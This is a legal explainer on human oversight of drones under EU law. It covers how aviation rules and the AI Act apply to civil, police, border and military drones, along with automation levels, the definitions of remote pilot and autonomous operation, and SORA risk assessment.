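# Human oversight of military and civilian drones under EU law

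## Drones, autonomy and the people who supervise them

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with the equipment people use to control it remotely. Farmers spray crops with drones, film crews shoot footage with them, rescue services use drones with thermal cameras to search for missing people, and armed forces use them for surveillance and attacks. Many drones now do part of their work without anyone steering them, and several provisions of EU law call for a person to remain able to supervise them. The wording of these provisions differs between civil flight, police work and weapons.

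The EU's legal term for a drone is "unmanned aircraft system", or UAS. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that the various terms describe broadly the same thing but refer to different parts of it, since an "unmanned aircraft" is only the part that flies, while a UAS also includes the controller on the ground and the communications between them. In ordinary speech, "drone" is used for both.

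### The parts of a drone system

The main rules for flying civil drones are in Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reprints with its own commentary in a consolidated rulebook. The rulebook's legal definition of a drone system is the aircraft plus a "control and monitoring unit", which may be a handheld controller or a room full of screens. A radio connection, the command-and-control link, carries commands from the unit to the aircraft and sends back the aircraft's position and condition.

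A drone carries sensors, such as a satellite receiver and cameras, and software that turns their readings into motor commands. Even when a pilot steers by hand, software usually keeps the drone level. Payload is anything the drone carries that plays no part in flying it, such as a camera that films a wedding. A camera through which the software spots a power line is not payload, though some drones use one camera for both jobs.

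A drone's operator is the person or organisation that runs the flight, such as a delivery company. The remote pilot is the individual responsible for conducting the flight safely. A hobbyist usually fills both roles.

### One flight, from planning to landing

An operator who wants to fly medicine by drone from a pharmacy to a village eight kilometres away and drop the package in a garden would normally need an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The lightest category of EU drone rules excludes both flying this far out of sight and dropping anything.

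Before launch, the operator marks out three zones. The "flight geography" is the airspace in which the drone should stay if all goes well. Around it is a "contingency volume", where the pilot has room to bring a straying drone back. The "ground risk buffer" is the surrounding strip of ground on which the drone would probably fall if it left both. The operator has to size these zones to allow for navigation errors and delays, and EASA includes human delay. Somebody also decides at this stage what the drone will do if the link fails, such as fly home or land at once. People have the most time to think before launch, but they also know the least then about what will happen during the flight.

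During the flight, the remote pilot follows the drone on a screen, and a function called geo-awareness warns when the drone is about to breach an airspace limit. If the drone leaves its flight geography, the pilot should steer it back. If that does not work, the pilot should trigger the flight termination system, if the drone has one, before the drone leaves the contingency volume. All of this needs a working link, and once the link is lost, the drone follows the instructions programmed before take-off.

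A person supervising a drone may have very little time to prevent harm. Suppose a child runs into the garden just as a delivery drone is about to drop a package. The pilot can prevent an injury if the drone waits for a command before releasing anything, or if the screen shows the child and a stop command arrives soon enough. Other functions act too fast for anyone to correct them in the moment. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, whose sensitivity and trigger distance a person can set in advance. Software that swerves a drone away from a helicopter is much the same, so a person may have to exercise control over it hours before take-off.

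After a flight, people can read the logs, correct the settings and report what happened. According to the newsletter Cyviation, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1821 requires operators to report flights that exceeded their authorised airspace, as well as poor planning that endangered another aircraft or a person. These steps can make the next flight safer and help establish who is responsible for the last one, but they cannot help a child who has already been harmed.

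### Navigation, perception and action

"Autonomous drone" is a vague description, because a drone does several things and its makers can automate each of them separately. Three functions matter most for supervision:

- Navigation is choosing and holding a course, height and speed.
- Perception is recognising what the sensors pick up, for instance that a warm shape is a person.
- Action is doing something to the world below, such as dropping a parcel or striking a target.

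A mapping drone that flies a programmed grid over a field has automated navigation, but it need not recognise anything and does not drop anything. A rescue team might steer its drone by hand while software marks possible survivors in the thermal image, so only perception is automated. The medicine drone could fly itself to the village while a person still controls the release.

Controlling one of a drone's functions does not mean controlling the others. A pilot who can turn the aircraft around at any moment may have no way to notice that the software has mistaken a person for a bush. The functions also rely on one another's output, so a mistake in perception can lead to one in navigation or action even when each part works as designed.

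Regulators have begun to take drones apart in this way. JARUS, an international group of experts from aviation authorities, published a method for it: Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, define levels of automation and assess the roles of manufacturer, operator, pilot and regulator at each. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of that document, uses the mode in which a drone follows its owner around as an example. Sensing the human, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles each get their own level. The summary also works through all six levels for a single small task, control of airspeed:

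- Level 0: the pilot works the throttle without any measurement of airspeed.
- Level 1: the system displays the airspeed and its limits, and the pilot adjusts the throttle.
- Level 2: the pilot commands a speed, and the machine sets the throttle.
- Level 3: the machine chooses the speed under the pilot's supervision.
- Level 4: the machine chooses the speed and alerts the pilot if it breaches set limits.
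- Level 5: nobody expects the pilot to monitor the speed or intervene at any stage.

The step from level 3 to level 4 probably matters most for supervision, because the person stops watching the drone and waits for an alarm instead. The person then depends on the machine to detect its own problems. EU Drone Port's example of level 4 is the "drone-in-a-box", a surveillance drone that works from its own docking station.

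EU drone law does not divide autonomy into levels. It defines an operation as autonomous when the remote pilot is unable to intervene. In *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, Nawaz (2024) objects that this definition makes autonomy all-or-nothing when in practice it is a spectrum.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's role with terms that refer to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. People use these terms loosely, but Baum and Laux define them more precisely by asking, in effect, what happens if the person does nothing.

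A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot produce its result without them. For example, a drone delivering medicine may hover over a garden and release the package only after the pilot presses a button. Baum and Laux call this kind of involvement a gate.

A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by default and the person can stop or change what it does. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Where is civilian drone research going?* reports that delivery companies increasingly work this way, with one person supervising a whole fleet of semi-autonomous drones.

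When a person is *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene while the system runs. An example would be a weapon that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and dives on it with no one able to call it off. The European Parliamentary Research Service uses this criterion to distinguish armed drones, which allow human intervention, from lethal autonomous weapons, which operate entirely by themselves. This distinction is slightly too simple, because a person might approve every strike by an armed drone while software decides which objects that person sees. This is one reason the debate on weapons focuses on "meaningful human control", which requires more than a human somewhere in the process.

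During one flight, the same pilot can be in the loop for the release, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for a sudden swerve. So the statement "there is a human in the loop" is vague unless the speaker names the function.

Baum and Laux also have a reservation about ladders of automation that bears on Nawaz's proposal. On the older, widely used scale they criticise, the computer acts at one level only if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more increment, but the human's role has changed from permitting the action to stopping it. The two positions seem compatible, since autonomy can come in degrees and still include a difference in kind, but a law built on a spectrum would have to mark where that difference falls.

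Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect others better than somebody at a gate who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them. The person at the gate is in the loop but oversees nothing. They are right, but a gate is safer if the pilot looks away, because the drone keeps its package on board until someone approves the release. With only a switch, the drone drops the package unless the pilot stops it. This favours gates for acts nobody can undo. The case for them is much weaker for flying itself, because a drone uses up its battery while it waits for instructions.

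### Beyond the pilot's sight

A person's ability to supervise a drone also depends on what they can see. Under EU law, a flight is within visual line of sight if the remote pilot keeps continuous, unaided visual contact with the aircraft and can steer it clear of people, obstacles and other aircraft. Every other flight is "beyond visual line of sight" (BVLOS). A BVLOS pilot relies mainly on data from the equipment, and if one radio link carries both the picture and the commands, the pilot loses both when that link fails.

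Remote pilots often have a poor view from the drone. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, an older American publication, a speaker described sensors that had a very narrow field of view and often pointed away from the direction of flight. Pilots struggled to work out where the aircraft was. She cited Air Force data in which drones had six times the mishap rate of crewed aircraft. Those figures can't be applied to a delivery drone in 2026. The narrow view is a more lasting problem, though several cameras and a wider field of view reduce it.

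Traffic rules add another difficulty. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) explains that the existing rules assume a pilot on board who can see and avoid other aircraft. JARUS expects automation to take over routine traffic tasks, while one operator may manage a fleet. An article from the University of Oslo describes U-space, the EU's traffic-management system for low-flying drones, as largely automated by design, with digital systems informing the drones and no human controllers in between. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category* covers EASA's 2026 plan for a lighter version that would enable large-scale flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

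### Who writes the rules

That plan is a proposal, and in EU aviation the difference between a proposal, a rule and a piece of advice is large. The layers are these:

| Layer | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | European Parliament and Council | Yes | Regulation 2018/1139, the "Basic Regulation" for civil aviation |
| Delegated act | European Commission, to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law | Yes | Regulation 2019/945, on how makers design and build drones |
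| Implementing act | European Commission, to make a law apply uniformly | Yes | Regulation 2019/947, on how people fly them |
| Means of compliance and guidance | EASA | No | EASA's commentary on Regulation 2019/947 |
| Technical standards | Bodies such as EUROCAE (aviation equipment) and ISO | Not by themselves | Specifications for communication and navigation equipment |

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, belongs in the top row beside the Basic Regulation. National aviation authorities apply and enforce the drone rules, and EASA's *Drone Regulatory System* leaves some matters, including fines, to member states.

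A new implementing rule normally starts as an EASA draft. EASA consults on it and sends an opinion to the Commission, a committee adopts the draft regulation, and Parliament and Council then scrutinise it. The text is not binding until that process ends. In June 2026, for example, EASA discussed with industry a draft that, according to DroneXL (2026), would lower the weight threshold for compulsory registration and training from 250 grams to 100.

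The non-binding layers still affect operators. An operator who follows an "acceptable means of compliance" is treated as having complied with the rule behind it, while one who uses another method must provide evidence that it meets the rule's intent. JARUS cannot legislate, but EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) records that an EASA decision of September 2025 added to this layer the latest version of JARUS's method for grading the risk of a flight, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The rulebook has grown accordingly, from 265 pages in 2020 to 617 in June 2026 by the count in Drones' *Guidance for drone pilots* (2026).

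Much of the detail on human supervision is in these lower layers. For example, the definition of autonomous operation is binding, but the note that a flight with a lost link is not an autonomous operation is only guidance. EASA accepts that it has no authority to interpret EU law. That authority belongs to the courts, and ultimately to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A court hearing such a case would find less guidance on what a person overseeing a drone must be able to do than the length of the rulebook suggests. Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, finds the definition of "remote pilot" problematic and the design rules inadequate for drones that operate themselves. Baum and Laux offer a general standard, under which an overseer is someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and to intervene where necessary to reduce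 its risks substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to define. For the pilot of the medicine drone, the standard might require seeing the child, understanding what the software is about to do, and having a command that still works and enough time to use it. It might also require much less, perhaps only a screen and a button.

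## Which EU rules apply to which drone

Which EU rules apply to a drone depends much more on who uses it, and for what, than on the machine. A drone delivering medicine to a village flies under EU civil aviation law. If a fire brigade sent the same drone along the same route to inspect a burning barn, that law would largely not apply to the flight in most of the EU. If an army sent it, the AI Act would not apply either.

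The Basic Regulation (Regulation 2018/1139) and the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) set the outer limits of which drones EU rules cover. The Basic Regulation is the basis for the detailed drone rules in Regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947. The Basic Regulation and the AI Act each have their own exclusions, which only partly overlap.

### State flights and civil aviation law

The Basic Regulation covers the design, production, maintenance and operation of aircraft, including drones. The main exception is Article 2(3)(a), reprinted in EASA's *Article 1* (2018). It excludes aircraft "while carrying out" military, police, customs, border control, firefighting, coastguard, search and rescue or similar activities. The exception applies only if a member state controls the activity and is responsible for it, and if the activity is carried out in the public interest by or on behalf of a body with public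 powers.

The words "while carrying out" tie the exclusion to the activity, so EU aviation law can apply to some of a police drone's flights and not others. The Regulation does not cover a flight to search for a burglar, but it probably covers one to film a recruitment video, which is hard to call a police activity. A private contractor flying for the coastguard is also excluded, because the contractor acts on a public body's behalf. The Regulation does cover a security company guarding a warehouse, even if its work closely resembles policing.

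On excluded flights, states must still ensure "due regard" to the Regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, keep these aircraft safely apart from others. This duty concerns aviation safety in general and does not require that a person be able to intervene. Such a requirement has to come from national law, which may not include one. CCAA's *State Aircraft*, a notice from the Croatian civil aviation authority, names a national ordinance on the maintenance and airworthiness of state-used aircraft that would otherwise fall under EU rules. According to the notice, there is no regulation for other aircraft on state activities.

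Under Article 2(6), a state can also choose to apply any of four sections of the Regulation to some or all of its own excluded activities: Section I on airworthiness, Section II on aircrew, Section III on air operations and Section VII on unmanned aircraft. The Commission can object if it considers that the provisions cannot work for those activities, and the state can stop applying them at any time.

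Nine states had done this by February 2025, according to EASA's *List of Active Article 2(6) of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2025), but only the Netherlands explains a decision about drones there. Since January 2022 it has applied Section VII to its coastguard, to search and rescue, and to other state work such as surveying and inspecting infrastructure, because many local public bodies had never operated aircraft before. The Dutch entries do not mention police, border control or firefighting. Going by the list, the Dutch police therefore do not have to follow the EU drone rules, but a Dutch municipality that inspects a bridge by drone does.

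### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it also covers a private contractor working for an army. The 2026 amendments did not change this paragraph, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act has no such exclusion for police forces, border guards or fire services. It therefore applies to the AI on board a police drone, even though EU aviation law does not cover the drone's flight.

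The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public summary of the Act, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. That is slightly misleading, since Article 2(3) turns on marketing and use and does not mention design. The difference matters for dual-use drones, meaning those with both civil and military uses. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* has the explanatory text on them, which covers three situations:

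- An army's drone goes to a civil task such as flood relief, even temporarily. The Act applies, and whoever uses the drone for that task should make sure its AI complies.
- A maker sells one system for both military and civil purposes. The Act applies and the maker should comply, but an army may still use the system outside the Act.
- An army buys a civil drone and uses it, modified or not. The Act does not apply.

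Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and the one on civil drones used by an army is loosely worded. Read literally, it excludes the whole "system" from the Act, so the maker of a popular camera drone would be freed from its civil duties as soon as one army bought a unit. The words "in so far" in the binding article support a narrower reading that excludes only the army's use, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant.

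The border between national security and police work is much less clear. The Act covers law enforcement, which it defines to include preventing threats to public security. A drone that watches a demonstration for possible attackers could fall on either side. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, the two are hard to separate in practice, and a future ruling could bring the national security exclusion into line with the Court of Justice's stricter case law. A government that relabels a police drone as a national security tool therefore takes a legal risk.

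### Drones in Annex I, Section B

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use, such as remote biometric identification, is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product regulated by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product.

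Annex I has two sections. Products under the laws in Section A get the full set of high-risk duties. The Basic Regulation is in Section B, and the entry, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, extends to the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft, their parts and the equipment that controls them remotely. For Section B products, Article 2(2) as amended in 2026 leaves very little of the Act:

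- Article 6(1), which classifies the system as high-risk;
- Article 60a, which lets member states permit trials in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and set transitional and final provisions.

Three further articles, on supervised test environments called sandboxes, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Article 14 is not among the articles that apply, so a drone's collision-avoidance software can be legally high-risk even though the Act does not require its maker to design it for human oversight.

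Article 60a, added in 2026, provides for trials that check systems against Articles 8 to 15, under a plan that the maker and the authority agree on. A drone maker may therefore test its software against an oversight requirement even though that requirement does not bind it.

The special treatment covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The same drone can also carry face recognition software, which is high-risk under Article 6(2) and fully subject to Article 14.

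Much then depends on the definition of a safety component, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote. The definition now includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation or performance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

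Collision avoidance software clearly meets the definition. Software that makes a drone follow its owner should also meet it, even if the maker advertises the feature as a convenience, because a failure could endanger the person close to the spinning rotors. Software that marks possible survivors in a thermal image is harder to classify, and the definition supports either answer. If the software misses someone, the drone hits nobody, but a rescue team may leave an injured walker behind.

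### What "taken into account" requires

The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 adds a paragraph to several articles of the Basic Regulation that let the Commission write detailed rules. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, when those rules concern AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". These requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15, include human oversight.

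Article 108 made this change in six places: Articles 17 and 19 on airworthiness, Articles 43 and 47 on air traffic management, and Articles 57 and 58 on drones. Article 57 is the basis for rules on how people fly drones, and Article 58 is the basis for rules on design. The preamble of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) cites Article 58. The text in *Substantive Requirements* (2018) expressly lets the Commission specify when drones must have collision avoidance or automated landing.

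Regulation 2026/1744 added the same paragraph to seven more articles. The text of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) and the headings in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) show how little they have to do with drones:

| New articles | Subject | Connection with drones |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Training and testing of pilots and cabin crew | None directly; the section concerns crewed aircraft |
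| 31 and 32 | Air operations | None directly; both cover aircraft "other than unmanned aircraft" |
| 36 and 39 | Aerodromes | Only where drones use an aerodrome |
| 50 and 53 | Air traffic controllers | Only where controllers handle drone traffic |

Articles 27, 31 and 32 could matter in one way. Articles 57 and 58 allow the Commission to base drone certificates on the requirements for crewed aircraft. If it did so for a heavy cargo drone, AI provisions written for airline training or operations might apply to it too. The 2026 extension changes nothing for the medicine drone, because Articles 57 and 58 already contained the duty.

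That duty is weaker than the equivalent for machinery, which Regulation 2026/1744 moved into Section B. For machinery, the Commission must adopt new rules that "ensure" the AI Act's requirements "are reflected", provide a level of protection consistent with the Act, and apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation paragraph does not oblige the Commission to adopt anything, and it sets no required level of protection or deadline. The machinery provision also extends to quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The aviation paragraph covers only Articles 8 to 15, which leaves out the duties of the organisation that uses the system.

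The Basic Regulation already contained stronger wording that the drafters of Article 108 could have used. When the Commission writes rules on air operations, it must "ensure compliance" with the Regulation's essential requirements and take "due account" of international standards.

Recital 44 of the 2026 Regulation provides some evidence for a stricter reading, since the aim stated there is to ensure that the high-risk requirements are "fully covered" when the Commission adopts aviation rules. But the same recital refers to the particular features of civil aviation and rules out interference with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. A recital also cannot change a rule that the requirements be "taken into account" into a rule that they be "applied".

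The duty is probably procedural. The Commission has to consider each requirement and have a reason for leaving any out. Suppose it amends Regulation 2019/945 to require AI collision avoidance on delivery drones, but does not address in the preparatory file whether the pilot can override it. That would look like a breach, and a court might annul the amendment. If the Commission instead explained in the file that an override during a half-second swerve would cause more collisions than it prevented, it would probably have met the duty, even though the pilot gained no new power.

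The paragraph binds only the Commission, so someone hit by a drone could not claim that the operator infringed Article 108. It also applies only when the Commission adopts rules, so it leaves the 2019 drone regulations unchanged until they are amended.

### Which date governs what

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed most of them, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter for drones are now these:

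| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110, including the Commission's duty under Article 108 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the transition for high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

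Article 2(2) exempts Section B products, including delivery drones, from Article 14, so 2 August 2028 is not a deadline for delivery drones to satisfy it. The only change for a drone's safety components on that date is that they will be classified as high-risk. No date has been set for the aviation rules that are supposed to follow.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, this exemption applies to the type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore buy a face-recognition model that went on sale in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

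### Five drones

| Drone | Rule on flight | Rule on AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone with AI collision avoidance | Regulations 2018/1139, 2019/945 and 2019/947 | AI Act only through future aviation rules | No deadline for those rules |
| Police drone with face recognition | National law with "due regard" to safety, unless the state has opted in | Article 5 now; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Possibly the AI that steers the drone |
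| Border surveillance drone | The same as for police | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 if it detects, recognises or identifies people | Software that tracks only boats or vehicles |
| Strike drone developed with EU money | National military rules with "due regard" to safety | AI Act excluded; international law and funding conditions | No general EU law on oversight in use |
| One model for a fire service and an army | National law for both, unless the state has opted in | AI Act for the maker and the fire service, but not for the army's use | Perhaps no high-risk duties, even for the fire service |

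The delivery drone's collision avoidance may not be high-risk. If the maker can lawfully assess the drone without an outside body, the system probably does not meet the second condition in Article 6(1). The 2026 amendments add that an outside assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, does not count towards that condition. This could matter for drones, which depend on radio. The indirect route would still apply, because the paragraph in Articles 57 and 58 refers to AI "safety components" whether or not they are high-risk.

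Suppose police fly a drone over a fairground to find a missing child by matching faces live. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions that include searches for missing people. Even then, police need prior authorisation except in urgent cases. From December 2027, subject to the transitional rules, the face recognition system must also be designed so that the officer checking the matches can oversee it. Any similar requirement for the officer flying the drone would have to come from national law.

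The rules that apply to a police drone depend partly on where the force got it. The maker of an ordinary commercial model had to follow EU design rules to sell it. If the force commissioned a drone solely for police work, the Basic Regulation may never have covered it. It would then be doubtful whether the drone is an Annex I product under the AI Act, and its collision avoidance system might fall outside both laws.

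Annex III of the AI Act includes AI that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration and border control, except for checking travel documents. This plainly covers drone software that detects people near a border fence by their body heat. It is less clear whether it covers software that tracks inflatable boats. Border guards track the boats because of the people in them, but a maker could describe the software as a vessel detector to try to keep it outside Annex III.

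The aviation exclusion is harder to apply to flights for Frontex, the EU's border agency, because a member state must control the activity and be responsible for it. A joint operation led by a host state meets that condition more clearly than a flight the agency directs itself. If soldiers take over the patrol for defence purposes, the AI Act stops applying to the drone, even if it does much the same work as before.

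A strike drone developed with EU money still falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's military exclusion depends on purpose. Recital 24 treats public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force, and the EU's influence comes mainly through the conditions on its defence funding. Civil aviation law might still apply to a prototype, because a company that flies one on its own account, before any army has ordered it, is not clearly carrying out a military activity under a state's control.

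**The shared model.** Firefighting is on the aviation exclusion list, so the EU drone rules cover neither customer's missions unless the state has opted in. Selling to the fire service makes the maker subject to the AI Act, but it is not clear that this adds many obligations. Annex III covers AI that dispatches emergency services or prioritises patients, and software that spots a person in smoke does not fit that description well. The Act's requirements for collision avoidance apply indirectly, through aviation law, which does not govern the fire service's missions.

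The maker could also sell the army a separate version that falls outside the Act. If the army then lends those drones to a regional rescue service during a flood, the rescue service becomes responsible for the AI's compliance under recital 24, even though the maker never had to prepare the system for civil use.

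## The remote pilot and autonomous flight in civil drone law

Three regulations determine what a person has to do while a civil drone is in the air: 2019/947 on operations, 2019/945 on design and 2021/664 on U-space. Whether anyone has to be able to stop the drone depends mostly on two definitions.

### The two definitions

The Basic Regulation defines a remote pilot as a natural person "responsible for safely conducting the flight" by operating the flight controls. The pilot can do this by hand or, when the drone flies automatically, by monitoring its course and "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time".

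Article 2(17) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

These definitions classify a flight by whether the pilot can intervene, regardless of the drone's capabilities. A drone that replans its own route around a thunderstorm is flying automatically if a pilot can still turn it back, while a drone that only follows fixed waypoints is in autonomous operation if no pilot can intervene.

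The Regulation allows hobbyists to fly "free-flight" models, which nobody can steer after release. Even a model glider with no computer on board meets the literal definition of an autonomous operation. Samar Abbas Nawaz, the legal scholar who has written most about these definitions, would reserve "autonomous" for a drone that can make its own decisions. He objects in the University of Oslo's *Drones may soon fill our city skies, warns researcher* that the absence of a human does not make a drone truly autonomous.

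This test appeared earlier in a 2011 definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization, quoted by the think tank cep, which covers an aircraft "that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". Regulation 2019/947 applies the label to the operation instead of the aircraft, so the same drone can fly autonomously on one flight and under supervision on the next. The Basic Regulation is less consistent about this, since its definition of an unmanned aircraft, as EASA explains, includes one "designed to operate autonomously".

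### Cases near the line

If the pilot of the medicine drone cannot steer it and can only order it to land where it is, the operation is not autonomous, because ordering a landing is an intervention. But a remote pilot must be able to "change the course", and an order to descend arguably changes only where the flight ends. On a strict reading, the flight therefore has no remote pilot, even though it is not autonomous. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the landing as a change of course. The command's usefulness depends on whether the drone can land safely on what is below it, such as a field rather than a motorway.

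If a pilot sees the aircraft on screen with a ten-second delay, a drone flying at 20 metres per second is 200 metres further on than the screen shows. The pilot still counts as a remote pilot, because they can send a command at any moment and neither definition sets a time limit or a standard for the picture. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) tolerates similar delays elsewhere. If a pilot relies on observers to watch for other aircraft, their messages should take less than 15 seconds to arrive. A ground risk buffer sized to allow for delays helps protect people near the edge of the planned area, but not a child in the garden where the drone is due to drop its package.

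A drone's route might pass behind a hill, so that the pilot loses contact for 40 seconds on every trip. EASA's guidance says that a lost link does not make a flight autonomous, but this seems to be about failures, not planned gaps. The flight may therefore be autonomous for those 40 seconds. It is unclear whether that makes the whole operation autonomous, because the definition of an autonomous operation does not divide it into phases.

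Some drones will not enter forbidden airspace, whatever the pilot commands. Read literally, "at any time" would disqualify the pilot whenever the software blocks a command. A more sensible reading requires only that the pilot always have some effective command left, such as turning away or landing.

### What each category demands

Regulation 2019/947 divides flights into three categories by risk:

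| | Open | Specific | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Filming within sight | Delivery beyond the pilot's sight | Carrying passengers |
| Permission for the flight | None | Authorisation, declaration or operator certificate | Certification of drone and operator |
| Remote pilot | One for each flight | One for each flight, unless it is autonomous | Licensed "where applicable" |
| Autonomous operation | Excluded, apart from free-flight models | Allowed | Not excluded |

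In the open category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and normally stay within sight and below 120 metres. The pilot must "have the ability to maintain control of the unmanned aircraft", except when the link fails or the drone is a free-flight model. The pilot must also stop the flight if it endangers people, animals, property or the environment. These duties rule out autonomous operation in this category, although no provision expressly bans it.

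The line-of-sight rule has an exception for "follow-me" mode, in which the drone trails its pilot at up to 50 metres. Regulation 2019/945 requires that the pilot be able to regain control in this mode. Pilots of the lightest drones need only know the manufacturer's instructions. For most others, the European Commission requires an online course and an exam of 40 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 75%. The exam covers nine subjects, including the limits of human performance but not automation.

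The specific category covers most flights that break a limit of the open category, including the medicine delivery. Its pilots must be able to manage the drone's "flight path and automation", keep track of the situation, handle their workload and hand over control where necessary. An operator can get permission by applying for an authorisation, by declaring that the flight follows one of two standard scenarios, or by holding a certificate that lets it authorise its own flights.

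The standard scenarios set out the pilot's duties most concretely. The first covers flights within the pilot's sight over ground that the operator controls. The pilot may fly only one drone at a time, must check before take-off that the means of ending the flight works, and must trigger it if the drone seems about to leave its operational volume. The second scenario allows flight beyond the pilot's sight. If no observer is watching the airspace, the drone must automatically follow a pre-programmed course once it is out of the pilot's sight.

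The operator need not designate a remote pilot for autonomous operations in the specific category, but must ensure that "responsibilities and tasks" are properly allocated in every phase of the flight.

The certified category covers carrying people, some flights over crowds, and carrying dangerous goods that could put bystanders at high risk in an accident. The medicine drone could fall into this category if it brought back highly infectious samples. The words "where applicable" suggest that the drafters foresaw certified flights without a licensed pilot. However, the annex that lists pilots' duties covers only the open and specific categories, and certified flights follow operating rules written largely for crewed aircraft. The Regulation therefore leaves autonomous passenger drones possible but does not assign the pilot's work to anyone.

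### How SORA treats the person at the controls

An operator seeking an authorisation must assess the risks of the flight, including "the risk of human error in the application of the operational procedures". EASA accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), now in version 2.5, for this assessment. The text that EASA adapted for Europe sets targets of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours.

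The operator works out a ground risk class from the size and speed of the drone and the number of people below, and an air risk class from the airspace. Precautions can lower both classes, which together give the flight a level from I to VI. If the medicine drone has a final ground risk class of 4 and flies where crewed aircraft are rare, the flight is at level III. In moderately busy airspace, the same flight would be at level IV.

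The level determines how much the operator has to prove about 17 safety objectives. Five of them bear most directly on the pilot and the link:

| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew trained and current | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Radio link suitable for the operation | – | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Automatic protection of the flight envelope from human error | – | – | Low | Medium | High | High |
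| Safe recovery from human error | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Interface evaluated and suitable | – | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and movements within which the aircraft can fly safely. "Low" generally means a declaration is enough. "Medium" means the declaration must refer to supporting evidence, and "high" means the authority, or a body it designates, verifies the evidence. A dash means the operator does not have to show the authority anything.

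At level III, the medicine company can rely on the designer's declaration that the screen and controls suit the job. From level IV, EASA itself checks the design, according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). At every level, a separate provision of Regulation 2019/947 requires an interface that minimises the risk of pilot error and does not cause "unreasonable fatigue".

Under this method, the degree of automation does not affect the ground or air risk class. A drone whose software is very hard to supervise can therefore get the same level as one that a pilot steers by hand, if both are the same size and fly equally fast over the same people in the same airspace. Two of the five objectives in the table protect the flight from the pilot's mistakes. None of the 17 objectives is expressly about whether the pilot can correct a mistake by the software, although a good interface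 would help the pilot do so.

SORA addresses correcting the software through its definition of control. An operation is "in control" when the remote crew can manage the situation so that nobody is in immediate danger. It is out of control when the outcome "highly relies on providence" or when no contingency procedure can deal with the problem. By this definition, a lost link is not necessarily a loss of control, because a contingency procedure has dealt with the problem if the drone flies home as programmed.

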